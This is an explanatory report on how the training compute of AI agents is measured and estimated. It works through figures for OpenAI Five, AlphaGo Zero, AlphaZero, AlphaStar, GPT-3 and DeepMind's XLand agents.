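# Training compute and scaling trends for general-purpose AI agents

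## What is training compute, and how is it measured?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Almost every notable system today is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its coefficients, called parameters or weights, start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs become useful. Because training any such network comes down to multiplying and adding, researchers can place a Go-playing system from 2017 and a coding agent from 2026 on the same scale, even though the two do very different things.

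### Units, and why people count operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Notation varies, but many papers write "FLOPs" for a total and "FLOPS" for a speed. Large totals are often given in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs in a day. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this as 10¹⁵ × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Some authors round it to 10²⁰, which overstates a total by 16%.

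A more serious error comes from counting multiply-adds inconsistently. Neural networks mostly multiply a number by a weight and add the result to a running total, and chips do both in one instruction. Some authors and software tools count the pair as one operation. Chip makers and Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, count it as two. Mixing the conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

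Counting operations measures training compute better than the obvious alternatives, parameter counts and chip-days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that set the pattern for this kind of accounting, named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress and called compute "unusually quantifiable". Parameter counts ignore how long training lasted. In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while another with only 600 million took about 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Chip-days depend on the chip. Nvidia's A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s and its successor, the H100, at 989 trillion, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). The current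 generation's B300 reaches 2,250 trillion, so at peak speed it does about as much in a day as an A100 does in a week.

Compute totals also don't reflect how efficiently an algorithm used the operations, and neither Epoch AI nor the European Commission gives more weight to operations performed at higher numerical precision. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, but concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

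### Agents and how they learn

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal. Its core is a policy, a function that takes in what the agent has observed so far and gives a probability for each possible action. Each cycle of observation and action is called an environment step. OpenAI Five, for example, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that received about 16,000 numbers at each step and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game.

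Most agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning (RL). The agent acts, and the system records the attempt, called a rollout, along with the rewards it earned. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. This loop repeats with the updated agent, often for months. OpenAI Five's training split the loop across different machines. Ordinary processors ran the game, one pool of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) ran the network to choose actions, and another pool of GPUs computed the updates. After every 32 updates, the optimisers published new parameters for the agents playing the game to use.

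The loop has the same structure for language models. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides it into three phases: the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a reward model or another judge scores them, and the learning phase updates the model's parameters. The batches are large, around 8,000 responses per step for a typical 32-billion-parameter model, because only some attempts at hard problems succeed.

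Three kinds of agent differ in which stage of training uses most of their compute. A single-game agent, such as OpenAI Five, trains and plays in one game. An open-ended agent, such as DeepMind's XLand agents of 2021, trains on a very large or growing set of tasks and then faces tasks it has not seen. A language-model agent acts by writing text, running code or using software tools, and builds on a large language model that has already learned to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Single-game and open-ended agents have mostly learned from scratch or nearly so, and reinforcement learning (RL) accounts for most of their training compute. For a language-model agent, Epoch AI includes the compute used for pretraining in the total.

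### Counting operations

The more exact of the two standard methods starts from the network's design. Running the network once on one example is a forward pass. In a fully connected layer each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a network with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per forward pass. To learn, the system must also run a backward pass, which works out how a change in each weight would change the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this costs twice as much as going forward. Each layer needs one calculation for its own weights and a second for its inputs, so that the error signal can travel back to the layer before, and each calculation is about as large as the forward pass. Forward and backward together therefore cost three forward passes:

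training compute ≈ FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of times through the data

For a language model the examples are tokens, the words and word fragments it reads. With 2N FLOP per token going forward, the formula becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of training tokens. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model read 3.3 trillion tokens, and 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² gives the 7.5 × 10²² FLOP above.

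The formula leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer (the standard design for language models) compares each token with earlier ones. Attention costs more as the text in view grows, although the parameter count stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With N at about 12 × layers × width², the attention term is a fraction of the rest equal to

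context length ÷ (12 × width)

The 6ND estimate of training compute leaves out the attention operations that grow with context length. This omission was safe for the models it was developed on, which read 1,024 tokens at a time. For a model 8,192 wide that reads 100,000 tokens at once, the omitted operations about equal the ones 6ND counts, so the estimate misses half the total. Language-model agents normally have long contexts because they keep records of their earlier actions in view. In pretraining, the omitted term is often small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% for a recent language model that attends only within each document.

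Counting every parameter can overstate training compute. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token, so the count should include only the active parameters. The table that converts words into numbers also holds many parameters, but looking up a word in it requires no arithmetic.

Parameter count is an even worse guide to operations in image-processing networks, which are used by most agents that take images of a screen or a simulated world as input. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. OpenAI counted the operations by hand for DQN, DeepMind's early Atari-playing agent. Its first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 × 3 weights, or 3,072 weights in all, and applies them at 400 positions, for a total of 1.23 million multiply-adds. A later, fully connected layer has more than 200 times as many weights but performs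 only 0.66 million multiply-adds. The whole network has about 675,000 weights and performs 2.55 million multiply-adds per forward pass, so a count based on parameters is nearly four times too low.

### Working back from the hardware

Often nobody outside the company knows the design. The other method then multiplies what the hardware could have done by how well the developers used it:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

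Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a picture-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI's blog post gave the training effort for one version, iGPT-L, as roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip. Nvidia's datasheet lists 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI took utilisation to be 30%, and so

2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 94 petaFLOP/s-days. Only the 2,500 came from OpenAI. The company did not state the number format, and Epoch AI inferred 16-bit from the date and from the fact that a large company had trained a large model. The 30% is also a judgement: Epoch AI's default range for such a case was 30% to 40%, and it took the low end because the chip reaches its top speed only with networks of suitable shape. At 40% the answer would be 1.1 × 10²².

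Utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that a training run achieves, is usually the least reliable number in the product. Researchers compute it by multiplying tokens processed per second by the FLOP that each token requires, then dividing by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. It falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because work never divides perfectly among thousands of chips. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that when moving data is the bottleneck, the usual monitoring figure for how busy a chip is may stay high while utilisation drops. The definition also excludes recomputation, which means repeating some operations to save memory, and the Commission lets developers exclude it too.

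Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical hardware utilization for large distributed runs. The published figures it collected range more widely, from 25% for GPT-3 to a reported 62% for GSPMD, software that splits training across many chips. Google used GSPMD to train its LaMDA model at 56.5%. For the newer B300 chips, *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining, 18% when warm-up after restarts is included, and 13.7% for a later stage with 32,000-token contexts. An outsider who assumed 40% would overstate the compute used in steady pretraining by a factor of 1.9 and in the later stage by a factor of 2.9.

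Estimates from hardware use and from operation counts tend to agree when both are available. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, OpenAI estimated 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days from hardware use (two GPUs running for five and a half days at an assumed 33% utilization) and 0.0054 from counting operations. Epoch AI compared the methods on a handful of models and found that the estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. However, those models had enough published detail to apply both methods, which commercial systems usually lack. Epoch AI prefers operation counting when possible, gives each estimate a confidence band, and uses benchmark scores when a developer has disclosed almost nothing.

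### What reinforcement learning adds

Training on an existing example takes 6 FLOP per parameter. An RL agent must first generate its examples, and each step it takes requires a forward pass, which uses another 2 FLOP per parameter. If the system then trains on each step once, the total is 8N FLOP per step, where N is the number of parameters. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) counts the compute for its Dota 2 agents this way.

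Many systems train on the same steps more than once, and each repeat adds to the compute needed for updates. Berner and colleagues avoided this after finding that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning early in training. Hilton and colleagues did reuse data when training agents on Procgen, a set of simple video games with computer-generated levels. Their algorithm returned to old data in six extra rounds, for a total of nine forward and seven backward passes per step.

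Language-model researchers count passes in different ways. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts generation and one update. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a pass through a reference model, a frozen copy that keeps the policy (the model being trained) from drifting too far. *Neural Thickets* (2026) includes the reference model but counts only one forward pass for the policy, while the other two papers count separate passes for generating text and learning from it. *Neural Thickets* also covers a variant with a critic, a second network that predicts rewards and needs training too. The table assumes that all networks are the same size and use each weight once per pass.

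| Account | Forward passes | Backward passes | FLOP per parameter per step or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Hilton and colleagues, Dota 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Hilton and colleagues, Procgen | 9 | 7 | 46 |
| *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| *Neural Thickets*, no critic | 2 | 1 | 8 |
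| *Neural Thickets*, with critic | 3 | 2 | 14 |

Some published figures include less of the computation than any RL row in the table. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates its totals from the utilisation its training software logged during updates, so it omits generation and the reference model, which together account for 40% of the work under the ten-FLOP convention.

The per-token figures also assume that the system learns from everything it generates. When it does not, the two quantities need separate terms, as in the formula that *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses:

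C ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

Failed attempts can make up most of this sum. If a model needs R tries to find one correct solution to train on, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N FLOPs for every token in all R tries. With ten tries of equal length, generation takes 20N FLOPs for each token of the correct solution, while training on that token takes 6N.

Weight reuse further multiplies the compute per step for agents that take images as input. Hilton and colleagues' standard Procgen network has 1,242,112 parameters, so 6 × parameters gives about 7.5 million FLOP per step. They count 2.65 billion, about 356 times more. The extra passes explain a factor of about 7.7 (46/6). The remaining factor, coincidentally also about 46, comes from convolutional layers applying the same weights across the image. For an agent with such a network, 6 × parameters × steps is therefore a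 lower bound, and the true figure may be two orders of magnitude higher.

Training can also involve running networks other than the learner. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions of itself, whose moves also required forward passes. Some agents learn partly by imitating a teacher network, which must be trained beforehand and run during the agent's training. Others train side by side in a group, called a population, and the group's total compute can be many times the figure for one agent. There is no single rule for which of this compute to count. The Commission tells developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples they discard, but lets them leave out the training of teacher models, reward models and critics. By common convention, the count covers only the final training run and not the experiments before it.

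Accounts of training compute omit the environment more often than any other part. The game or physics simulation usually runs on ordinary processors, whose work is not included in a count of neural-network operations. Running it can cost as much as the learning. Berner and colleagues split OpenAI Five's spending into about 30% for the GPUs that computed updates, 30% for the GPUs that chose actions, 30% for the processors that ran the game, and 10% for overheads. Their headline compute figure covers only the updates. Hilton and colleagues include the environment by expressing its cost per step as Nₑ, the size of a network that would cost the same to run. The total is then proportional to (N + Nₑ) × steps, where N is the size of the network being trained. This formula supports the rule of thumb that it is seldom worth training a network that costs much less to run than its environment.

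For language-model agents, the environment may be a web browser or a suite of software tests, and training time becomes a poor guide to the number of operations. *ROSE* (2026), which profiles RL for such agents, finds that rollouts take over 70% of training time, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements from roughly 70% to over 90% for reasoning models. By the 8N count, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. Generation is slow because a model writes one token after another, which leaves much of each chip idle, and because the other attempts must wait for the slowest to finish.

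The hardware method can overestimate the compute used in a reinforcement learning run if it assumes the utilisation typical of pretraining. Suppose a cluster spends 70% of its time on rollouts and 30% on updates, and achieves 40% utilisation during the updates. If the updates account for three quarters of the FLOP, average utilisation over the whole run is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.75, or 16%. An estimate based on the number of chips, the length of the run and a pretraining utilisation of 40% would be 2.5 times too high.

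## How much compute trained the landmark game-playing agents?

Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents that beat the best human players or programs at Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2, and others that reached the top league of StarCraft II players. The training runs used between about 10²² and 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the largest used nearly as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Only the OpenAI Five paper gives a total. The other totals are estimates based on reported figures, such as games played or chips used and days of training, and some could be off by a factor of three or more.

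### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's training at 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days on April 13, 2019, when it beat the Dota 2 world champions, and at 820 ± 50 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. In FLOP:

770 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.7 × 10²²

820 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 7.1 × 10²²

They divided the run into segments with a constant model and batch size, used a software profiler to count the operations in one update on one GPU, and multiplied by the number of GPUs and updates. This meant they did not have to guess the GPUs' utilisation. Their 5–10% margin of error mostly reflects uncertainty about which operations should count, because the profiler also counted those used for logging and for some predictions that the agent did not need.

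The published details allow a rough check of the reported compute. By April 5, 2019, the run had made about 7 million updates, each on a batch of 1 to 3 million timesteps, with five heroes acting at every timestep. The model had about 43 million parameters for the first 40% of those updates and about 157 million afterwards. At six FLOP per parameter for each hero at each timestep, the total is 2.3 × 10²² FLOP with the smallest batches and 6.9 × 10²² FLOP with the largest. The reported figure is near the top of that range. By the same numbers, the agent would have learned from between 30,000 and 90,000 years of play, seen from one team's side.

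Including the forward passes that chose the actions, which OpenAI's total leaves out, would add about a third, for roughly 9.4 × 10²² FLOP.

OpenAI used up to 1,536 GPUs to update the network during 180 days of training spread across ten months. In that time, the game's publisher released new versions with different items and maps, and OpenAI let the agent use more of the game's features. In August 2018, OpenAI also doubled the size of the network's memory layer. Restarting after each change would have cost too much, so the team modified the trained network and continued training it, a practice they called surgery. To widen a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero. The enlarged network played exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new units. The team performed surgery more than twenty times. They switched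 to one new game version only eight days before the match with the champions.

After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final game version, network and settings. Training lasted about two months and used 150 ± 5 petaFLOP/s-days (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), 18% of the total for the original OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

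Rerun is the better figure for how much compute it takes to train a champion-level Dota 2 agent once the method is known, because it excludes the compute used to find that method. The larger figure includes some of that compute, but not the small experiments or false starts. Surgery also shows that the usual way of counting training compute is arbitrary. Berner and colleagues point out that if they had restarted training after five months, the total would have excluded the earlier work, even though OpenAI would have used just as much compute.

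### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned entirely by playing itself. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation follows a promising line of play to a new position and evaluates it with the network. The network then learns to predict the move the search rated highest and the eventual winner. In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, and these used nearly all the compute.

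In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two training runs. The larger lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions drawn from those games. They list 64 GPU workers for updating the network but do not say how many machines played the games.

The number of operations can still be estimated from the network's design. Course slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, describe 256 filters per layer and 39 residual blocks, each of which contains two convolutional layers. (The paper's "40 blocks" includes the opening layer.) With 3 × 3 filters applied at all 361 points of the board, one layer costs

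2 × 361 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP

and a forward pass through 78 of them about 3.3 × 10¹⁰. The missing number is the average length of a game. Berner and colleagues give 150 moves as typical for Go, while *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a blog post that tried to price the project, assumes 211. At 150 moves,

29 × 10⁶ games × 150 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP

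and at 211 moves the answer is 3.3 × 10²³. The updates add only 6 × 10²⁰, less than 0.3%. Test games between successive versions of the network add perhaps 4%.

Other estimates fall on both sides of this range. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which it had put at 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. That works out to about 1,740 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's database lists about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about half as much compute as GPT-3 by OpenAI's estimate, but slightly more by Epoch AI's.

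DeepMind's smaller AlphaGo Zero run used about 2 to 3 × 10²² FLOP over three days and 4.9 million games, with a network half as deep as the larger run's. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The larger run used about twelve times as much compute, and its program beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

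### AlphaZero and the problem of integer arithmetic

A few weeks later DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) disclosed much more about their hardware in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the networks. Each move took 800 simulations. They trained a separate network for each game.

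| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Time per move | Implied moves per game | Self-play operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 40 ms | 92 | 9 × 10²¹ |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 80 ms | 113 | 8 × 10²¹ |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 200 ms | 146 | 4 × 10²² |

The first four columns come from the paper. The implied game length is the total working time of the 5,000 chips divided by the number of games, then by the time per move. All three lengths are plausible, which suggests each chip handled one search at a time. The last column assumes a network the size of the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

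This also casts doubt on the blog post's reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero's hardware. Its estimate for the three-day run is 1,595 self-play machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs. But AlphaGo Zero did 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 a second, the same rate a single TPU seems to have managed for AlphaZero on Go. If so, one TPU per machine, or about 1,600 in total, would have been enough.

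Calling AlphaZero's operations "FLOP" is partly a convention, because first-generation TPUs multiply 8-bit integers and do no floating-point arithmetic in their main circuits. For Go, the network's only floating-point work was its training updates, which took 700,000 batches × 4,096 positions × 3 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Self-play, which ran the network in integer arithmetic, took nearly 300 times as many operations. A strict count of floating-point operations would therefore place AlphaZero among the landmark AI systems with the least training compute, even though its run occupied 5,000 specialised chips.

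Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its database handles such cases, reports integer operations instead of FLOP where integer operations were the relevant ones. This seems better for comparing how much calculation went into different agents, because the same network would have needed the same multiplications on a GPU. It is less suitable for comparing costs, because an 8-bit integer multiplication needs much less circuitry and energy than a 32-bit floating-point one. AlphaGo Zero's total probably has the same problem, since its time per move suggests that its self-play also ran on TPUs.

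The estimate also depends on the method. The 5,000 chips could have done at most 5.6 × 10²² operations in 34 hours, so the count for Go implies that they ran at about 70% of their peak. An estimate based only on the hardware figures and the 33% utilization that OpenAI typically assumed for GPUs would have been 1.9 × 10²², about half the count.

### AlphaStar and its league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, raises the question of how many agents to count. An agent that trains only against itself can go round in circles, learning a strategy that beats its last one but loses to an older one. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by training a league of twelve agents at once:

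- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and against past members of the league, especially those that often beat them.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

From time to time the system froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent.

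Each of the twelve trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs. "TPU" here could mean a single chip or a four-chip device, which would change the answer by a factor of four. The paper's description of the infrastructure settles it. Each agent had 16 eight-core devices to choose actions and a 128-core learner, which is another 16 devices. A device peaks at 420 trillion FLOP/s. With a utilisation of 33%,

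12 agents × 32 devices × 44 days × 86,400 s/day × 420 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

A single main agent accounts for 1.7 × 10²² of this total, and the three main agents together for 5.1 × 10²². The league eventually held almost 900 players, but nearly all of them were frozen copies. Counting each player as a separate agent with its own 44 days of training would give 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is 75 times too high.

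An estimate of the compute needed to produce AlphaStar's main agents should include the whole league, because training against exploiters made the main agents stronger. In smaller experiments, main agents that trained only with one another reached an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1,540, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824. OpenAI Five's published total excludes the compute used to choose actions, so a comparison with it should count only the learners' half of AlphaStar's hardware, which gives 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

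However, the 33% is a shaky guess. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed 10% for GPUs when a paper gave no better information, and at 10% the league's total falls to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Counting operations gives a much lower floor. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ over the 44 days, and the network has 139 million weights. At six FLOP per weight per step, all twelve learners together used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The real number must be higher, since the network applies many of its weights repeatedly, to every unit and every part of the map, but it is hard to tell how much higher without going through the architecture layer by layer.

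These totals also leave out an important input, human data. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and it kept using human strategies as a guide during RL. In an experiment without any human data, it reached an Elo rating of just 149. An earlier AlphaStar, which beat two professionals in December 2018, used less compute, with the technology site HEXUS reporting 16 TPUs per agent for 14 days. That version played only one race, on one map, with looser limits on its speed.

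### GPT-3 as a yardstick

GPT-3's training compute is much easier to estimate. In its 2020 paper, OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the paper's total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. OpenAI trained the model on V100 GPUs but did not publish the number of GPUs or the training time. At 25% utilisation, the run would have taken about 116,000 V100-days.

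### What the totals can be used for

| System | Date | Range of tasks | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | October 2017 | Go | 2.3–3.3 × 10²³ (OpenAI: 1.5 × 10²³; Epoch AI: 3.4 × 10²³) | Fair: games published, their length inferred; probably mostly integer operations |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Go, chess or shogi, one network each | Go 4 × 10²²; chess 9 × 10²¹; shogi 8 × 10²¹ | Fair: hardware and times published; mostly integer operations |
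| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | Dota 2 with 17 of 117 heroes | 7.1 × 10²², or about 9.4 × 10²² with action choice | Good: developers' own count |
| Rerun | July 2019 | As OpenAI Five | 1.3 × 10²², updates only | Very good: developers' own count, no surgery |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | StarCraft II, one main agent per race | League 2.0 × 10²³; one main agent 1.7 × 10²² | Weak: chips and days published, utilisation guessed |
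| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Many tasks posed as text | 3.1 × 10²³ | Very good: published total matches published sizes |

The totals in the table depend heavily on when the developers chose to stop training, so they don't reliably show which game needs the most compute. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee less than a quarter of the way through its Go training, after about 10²² operations. In chess it passed Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after about 4 × 10²¹. Rerun needed 1.3 × 10²² to surpass an agent that had beaten the Dota 2 world champions. Around 10²² operations or less was enough to reach this level in three very different games, given a method that already worked and a simulator that could supply unlimited practice. AlphaGo Zero's much larger total went mostly toward extra strength beyond that level.

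These figures don't show how much compute generality requires. AlphaZero's algorithm worked with the same settings for three board games, but the network that learned chess could not play Go. AlphaStar needed a separate agent for each race, and OpenAI Five could play only 17 heroes. Their developers did not test them on games they had not trained on, so there is no measure of breadth to compare with their training compute. GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and question answering after training with about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero used on one board game. That difference came from what the two systems trained on, which suggests that total compute is a poor guide to an agent's range unless the variety of its training tasks is also known.

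## How much compute trained DeepMind's XLand agents?

In July 2021, DeepMind introduced its XLand agents, which could attempt millions of tasks with a single network, and measured how well they handled tasks they had not trained on. It did not publish their training compute. The main outside estimate, by the researcher Anson Ho, is 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI Five used. Counting operations from the network's design gives less than a tenth of Ho's estimate. Either the hardware was mostly idle, or there was much less of it than Ho assumed.

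### A space of tasks instead of one game

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is a small 3D landscape with floors at different heights, ramps, and movable objects such as cubes and spheres. The game gives each player a goal built from four kinds of relation between players, objects and floors: near, on, see and hold. "Hold a yellow sphere" is a simple goal, and longer ones combine several relations using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the seeker.

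Software generates both the worlds and the games, so the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. A world of 9 × 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. If each goal has three alternatives of three relations each, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. The agent earns one point for every step in which its goal holds. It receives a colour image of 72 × 96 pixels and a coded version of its own goal. It does not see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

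### How the training worked

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from at that point in its training, so Stooke and colleagues screened them. The agent and a control policy that acted at random each played every candidate task ten times. The system kept a task if the agent seldom scored very high, the agent usually beat the control policy, and the control policy did badly. Each agent had its own thresholds for these tests, and the thresholds changed during training.

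A method called population-based training made those changes. Several agents trained side by side, and the system compared them every 100 million steps. In the later generations, one agent counted as stronger than another if it did at least as well on three measures of performance and at least 1% better overall. The weaker agent then received a copy of the stronger one's weights and settings, with small random changes to some of the settings. The final agent benefited from this selection, so its compute total should include the whole population.

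DeepMind ran the whole process five times, each with a new generation of networks. Each generation after the first spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent, a technique called distillation. New agents also played with and against the best earlier ones. The first two generations earned rewards for repeatedly achieving a goal and then undoing it, which pushed them to explore. The last three trained on the ordinary reward.

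In comparison runs of 20 billion steps per agent, replacing population-based training with a fixed set of eight agents lowered the best agent's performance by about 20%. Simplifying the network as well lowered it by roughly another 30%. Removing only the task screening lowered it by about 65%. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so most of these differences came from the method rather than the amount of training.

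### What the agents could do

The main test set had 1,678 pairs of worlds and games, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues kept these worlds and games out of training, along with versions of the games that differed only in object colours. The final agent earned at least some reward in 95% of the tasks. The other 5% were impossible even for a person, in some cases because they required the agent to make an opponent hold an object.

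Raw scores are hard to compare across games, so Stooke and colleagues divided them by the best score that a mixture of their trained agents could reach. The final agent's median was 112% of this reference, and it reached at least 82% on nine games in ten. After two generations, these figures were 79% and 23%. Because the reference came from other agents, these percentages do not show how the agent compares with people.

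Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide and seek. The agent earned a reward in 36 of them. In one demonstration, it needed to reach a higher floor in a world without ramps. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. It failed at tasks such as leading another player to a chosen floor or bridging a wide gap.

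Training the agent for a further 100 million steps on a single task, which took about 30 minutes, raised its score by an average of 340% across a selection of the hand-designed tasks. Agents trained from scratch for the same time mostly scored zero. The extra training was only about one four-thousandth of what the agent and its predecessors had already received, so the earlier broad training greatly reduced the amount needed to learn new tasks.

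This breadth was still limited, because the test tasks used the same physics, objects, controls and four relations as the training tasks, only in new combinations.

### What DeepMind disclosed

According to Stooke and colleagues, each agent trained on "8 TPUv3s" and processed about 50,000 steps per second. The figure of 100 million steps in about 30 minutes implies a similar rate, about 56,000 per second.

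The length of each generation appears only on a chart axis. Ho read the values as 15, 40, 25, 110 and 200 billion steps, or 390 billion in total. That is about 1,650 years of play at normal game speed. At the two published training speeds, it would have taken 81 or 90 days.

DeepMind's figures for the last generation differ. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives 200 billion steps per agent, on 3.4 million unique tasks. But a chart in the same post ends at 152 billion. For one analysis, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 equally spaced copies of the final agent, one every 10 billion steps, which implies 120 or 130 billion. The figures may differ because they selected the best agent from any point in the generation, so the run could have continued after that agent's last step. Replacing 200 billion with any of the lower numbers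 reduces the five-generation compute total by only 12% to 21%.

The population size is a more serious gap. It appears in neither the description of the training method nor the appendices on population-based training and its settings. The only related figure is for the comparison run, which used a fixed set of eight agents. A fair comparison would have used the same number of agents with and without population-based training, so this is some evidence for a population of eight. But the comparison runs were shorter than the main ones, and the main population may have been larger.

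Utilisation is also missing. Stooke and colleagues give neither an operation count nor the share of peak speed that the chips achieved.

### Two outside estimates

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, tried to estimate the cost in dollars. He priced eight TPUv3s at about $5,000 a month, took the last generation to have lasted 1.3 months, and guessed that it had 30 agents:

$5,000 × 1.3 months × 30 agents = $195,000

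He assumed that the earlier generations were quicker and cheaper, and estimated that the whole project cost about half a million dollars. Scaling his figure by the number of steps would give $380,000. He was surprised that his estimate was only about a tenth of what he had expected.

Ho estimated the FLOP directly, using the hardware method:

4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8 TPUs × 0.1 × 7.3 × 10⁶ s × 32 agents ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

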